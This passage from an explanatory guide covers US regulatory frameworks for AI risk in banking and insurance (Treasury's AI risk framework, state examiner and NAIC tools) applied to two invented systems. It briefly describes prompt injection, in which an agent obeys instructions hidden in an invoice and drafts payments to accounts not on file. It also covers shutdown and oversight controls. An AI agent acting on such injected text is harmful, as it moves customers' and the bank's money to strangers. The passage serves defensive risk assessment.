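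Avoiding the test does not protect a bank's certification. In the EyeMed case, the department treated EyeMed's earlier certifications as improper because the company had not complied.

### Treasury's framework

The US Treasury released the voluntary Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework on 19 February 2026. The Cyber Risk Institute, a non-profit coalition of financial firms and trade associations, helped write it, and more than 100 financial organisations took part. The framework adapts NIST's general guidance on AI risk into 230 control objectives, each describing a policy, process or step that reduces an AI risk. KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026) counts 81 objectives for governing AI, 47 for mapping its uses and risks, 59 for measuring them and 43 for managing them.

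A firm first completes a questionnaire that places it at one of four stages of AI adoption (initial, minimal, evolving or embedded). The number of objectives that apply rises from 21 at the initial stage to all 230 at the embedded stage. The invented bank would probably be at the embedded stage, because it built C itself and uses it in lending decisions. The stage describes the whole firm, which could mislead a small broker whose only AI is a purchased agent like B. Such a broker should check the agent against the objectives for later stages, even if the questionnaire places the firm at an early one.

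The objectives can be worded very generally. The first, GV-1.1.1, describes an organisation that "identifies, monitors, and integrates applicable laws, regulations, contractual obligations, and sector requirements" into its AI policies and operations. For B and C, these would include Part 500's duty to assess risk and any vendor contract that limits testing.

American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks* describes other objectives that are more directly relevant to the two attacks. They cover a central AI inventory, standards for data quality and provenance (where data came from), checks on vendors' data practices, defined roles for human oversight, and ways to shut a system down. The provenance and vendor objectives should help a bank find out whether anyone trained a model on customer records. The oversight and shutdown objectives matter more for prompt injection.

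The shutdown objective concerns systems that perform inconsistently, which is a poor trigger for B because an agent that obeys a hidden instruction can still look reliable. The bank should add its own trigger, such as a draft payment to an account not on file. Ram Varadarajan, head of the security company Acalvio, had urged Treasury to prioritise prompt injection and to require automatic cut-offs for agents whose outputs break set limits. Such a cut-off would suit B better than one based on inconsistent performance.

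KPMG, which contributed to the framework and sells related services, says the framework "is not considered a risk assessment" and is not an exhaustive list of risks or controls. A bank could have a policy for every objective and still not know whether B follows instructions hidden in an invoice. The framework is more useful for finding gaps in ownership and documentation. Its reference guide gives five example controls and four examples of evidence for each objective, which a small firm could borrow for its own records.

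*New AI Risk Management Guides Can Help Community Banks* (Kuehner-Hebert, 2026) reports that the framework and the AI Lexicon were the first two of six resources Treasury planned. Topics planned for the other four included data security and fraud.

### What state examiners ask for

The Conference of State Bank Supervisors, which represents state regulators, released its own AI Supervisory Framework on 16 September 2026. *CSBS Announces AI Supervisory Framework* (Targeted News Service, 2026) describes it as a resource for examining state-chartered banks and state-licensed non-banks. According to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026), it contains questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, so this framework may reach far more banks than the OCC's.

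An examination may start by asking where the institution uses AI. PYMNTS's *Exam Prep* (2026) warns that a firm that answers "nowhere" could still have to produce:

- its software and vendor inventories
- its list of approved tools
- records of recent changes to its platforms.

An examiner can compare these documents with the risk assessment to find AI features the bank has missed, and the bank can make the same comparison before the examiner arrives. The documents would show which systems exist but not whether anyone has tried to attack them, so the bank should also have its test records ready.

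Insurers face similar questions. Since March 2026, twelve states have been testing an AI Risk Evaluation Supplement from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the state insurance regulators' body. Its draft exhibits cover how much AI an insurer uses, how it governs that use, its high-risk systems and the data behind its models (Mondaq, 2026). NAIC minutes (2026) show that some states used the supplement in examinations they had already planned, while others sent it as a separate questionnaire. Each state can change or add questions, so one set of answers may not satisfy every state in which an insurer is licensed.

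### Whether voluntary lists become the standard

Lawyers disagree about how much weight to give these documents. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2026) argues that in supervision "frameworks become examination scaffolding". It expects examiners to go through Treasury's objectives one by one, asking who owns each control, which system enforces it and what evidence shows that it works. The format of the 230 objectives would make this easy. The firm also says that state regulators look to such guidance for emerging best practice.

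This prediction has some historical support. In 2015 the federal bank regulators' joint council published a voluntary Cybersecurity Assessment Tool, and many banks completed it because the OCC said its own examiners would use it. When the council retired the tool in 2025, the alternatives it suggested included another list from the Cyber Risk Institute.

The OCC, however, has disclaimed any such standard, and Morrison Foerster notes that OCC examiners are to tailor their work to the importance of each use. Federal regulators have also made it harder for examiners to issue and escalate criticism of banks. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat urged regulators to scrap those policies because they could obstruct oversight of AI-related risks. Under these limits, an examiner may find it difficult to criticise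 a bank merely for not meeting a voluntary objective.

Insurance regulators say their supplement is not a certification programme, a rating system or a new law. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* suggests that the supplement's practical effect may matter more than its formal status. That seems likely for the questions examiners ask, since a busy examiner will probably use a ready-made list. That does not mean a bank must meet every item. A bank that tests B thoroughly but organises its controls differently from Treasury's framework should be able to defend its choice.

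Stanley (2026) argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks must face these risks even if regulators consider definitive guidance impractical. Harker (2026) writes in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools for checking that AI systems operate safely. The federal position may also change. The OCC (2026) excluded generative and agentic AI from its model risk bulletin but said the agencies planned to request information on how banks use both.

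A sensible compromise is for the bank to compare its assessment with Treasury's list once a year and write a sentence about each relevant objective it has chosen not to follow. Lowenstein Sandler and KPMG both have a commercial interest in persuading firms to do more.

### Signs of a poor assessment

A common sign of a poor assessment is a single entry for "AI risk", rated medium, that covers every system the firm uses. Such an entry doesn't show that B can send money to a stranger or that C can reveal a borrower's income, and no single control would address both risks.

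A vendor's certificate should not take the place of test results in the record. If the vendor refused to allow a test, the bank should record the refusal and explain what it did instead.

A test result is also unreliable if the record omits the model version or the system's permissions. "Tested for prompt injection, no issues found" might refer to a model that the vendor replaced months ago, and B may have gained the power to change supplier records after the test.

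Finally, the entry may list no owner, or only a committee. The reviewer can ask who would reopen the assessment if the vendor changed B's model, and who could turn B off. If the staff don't know, the bank should assign both jobs before it relies on the rating.
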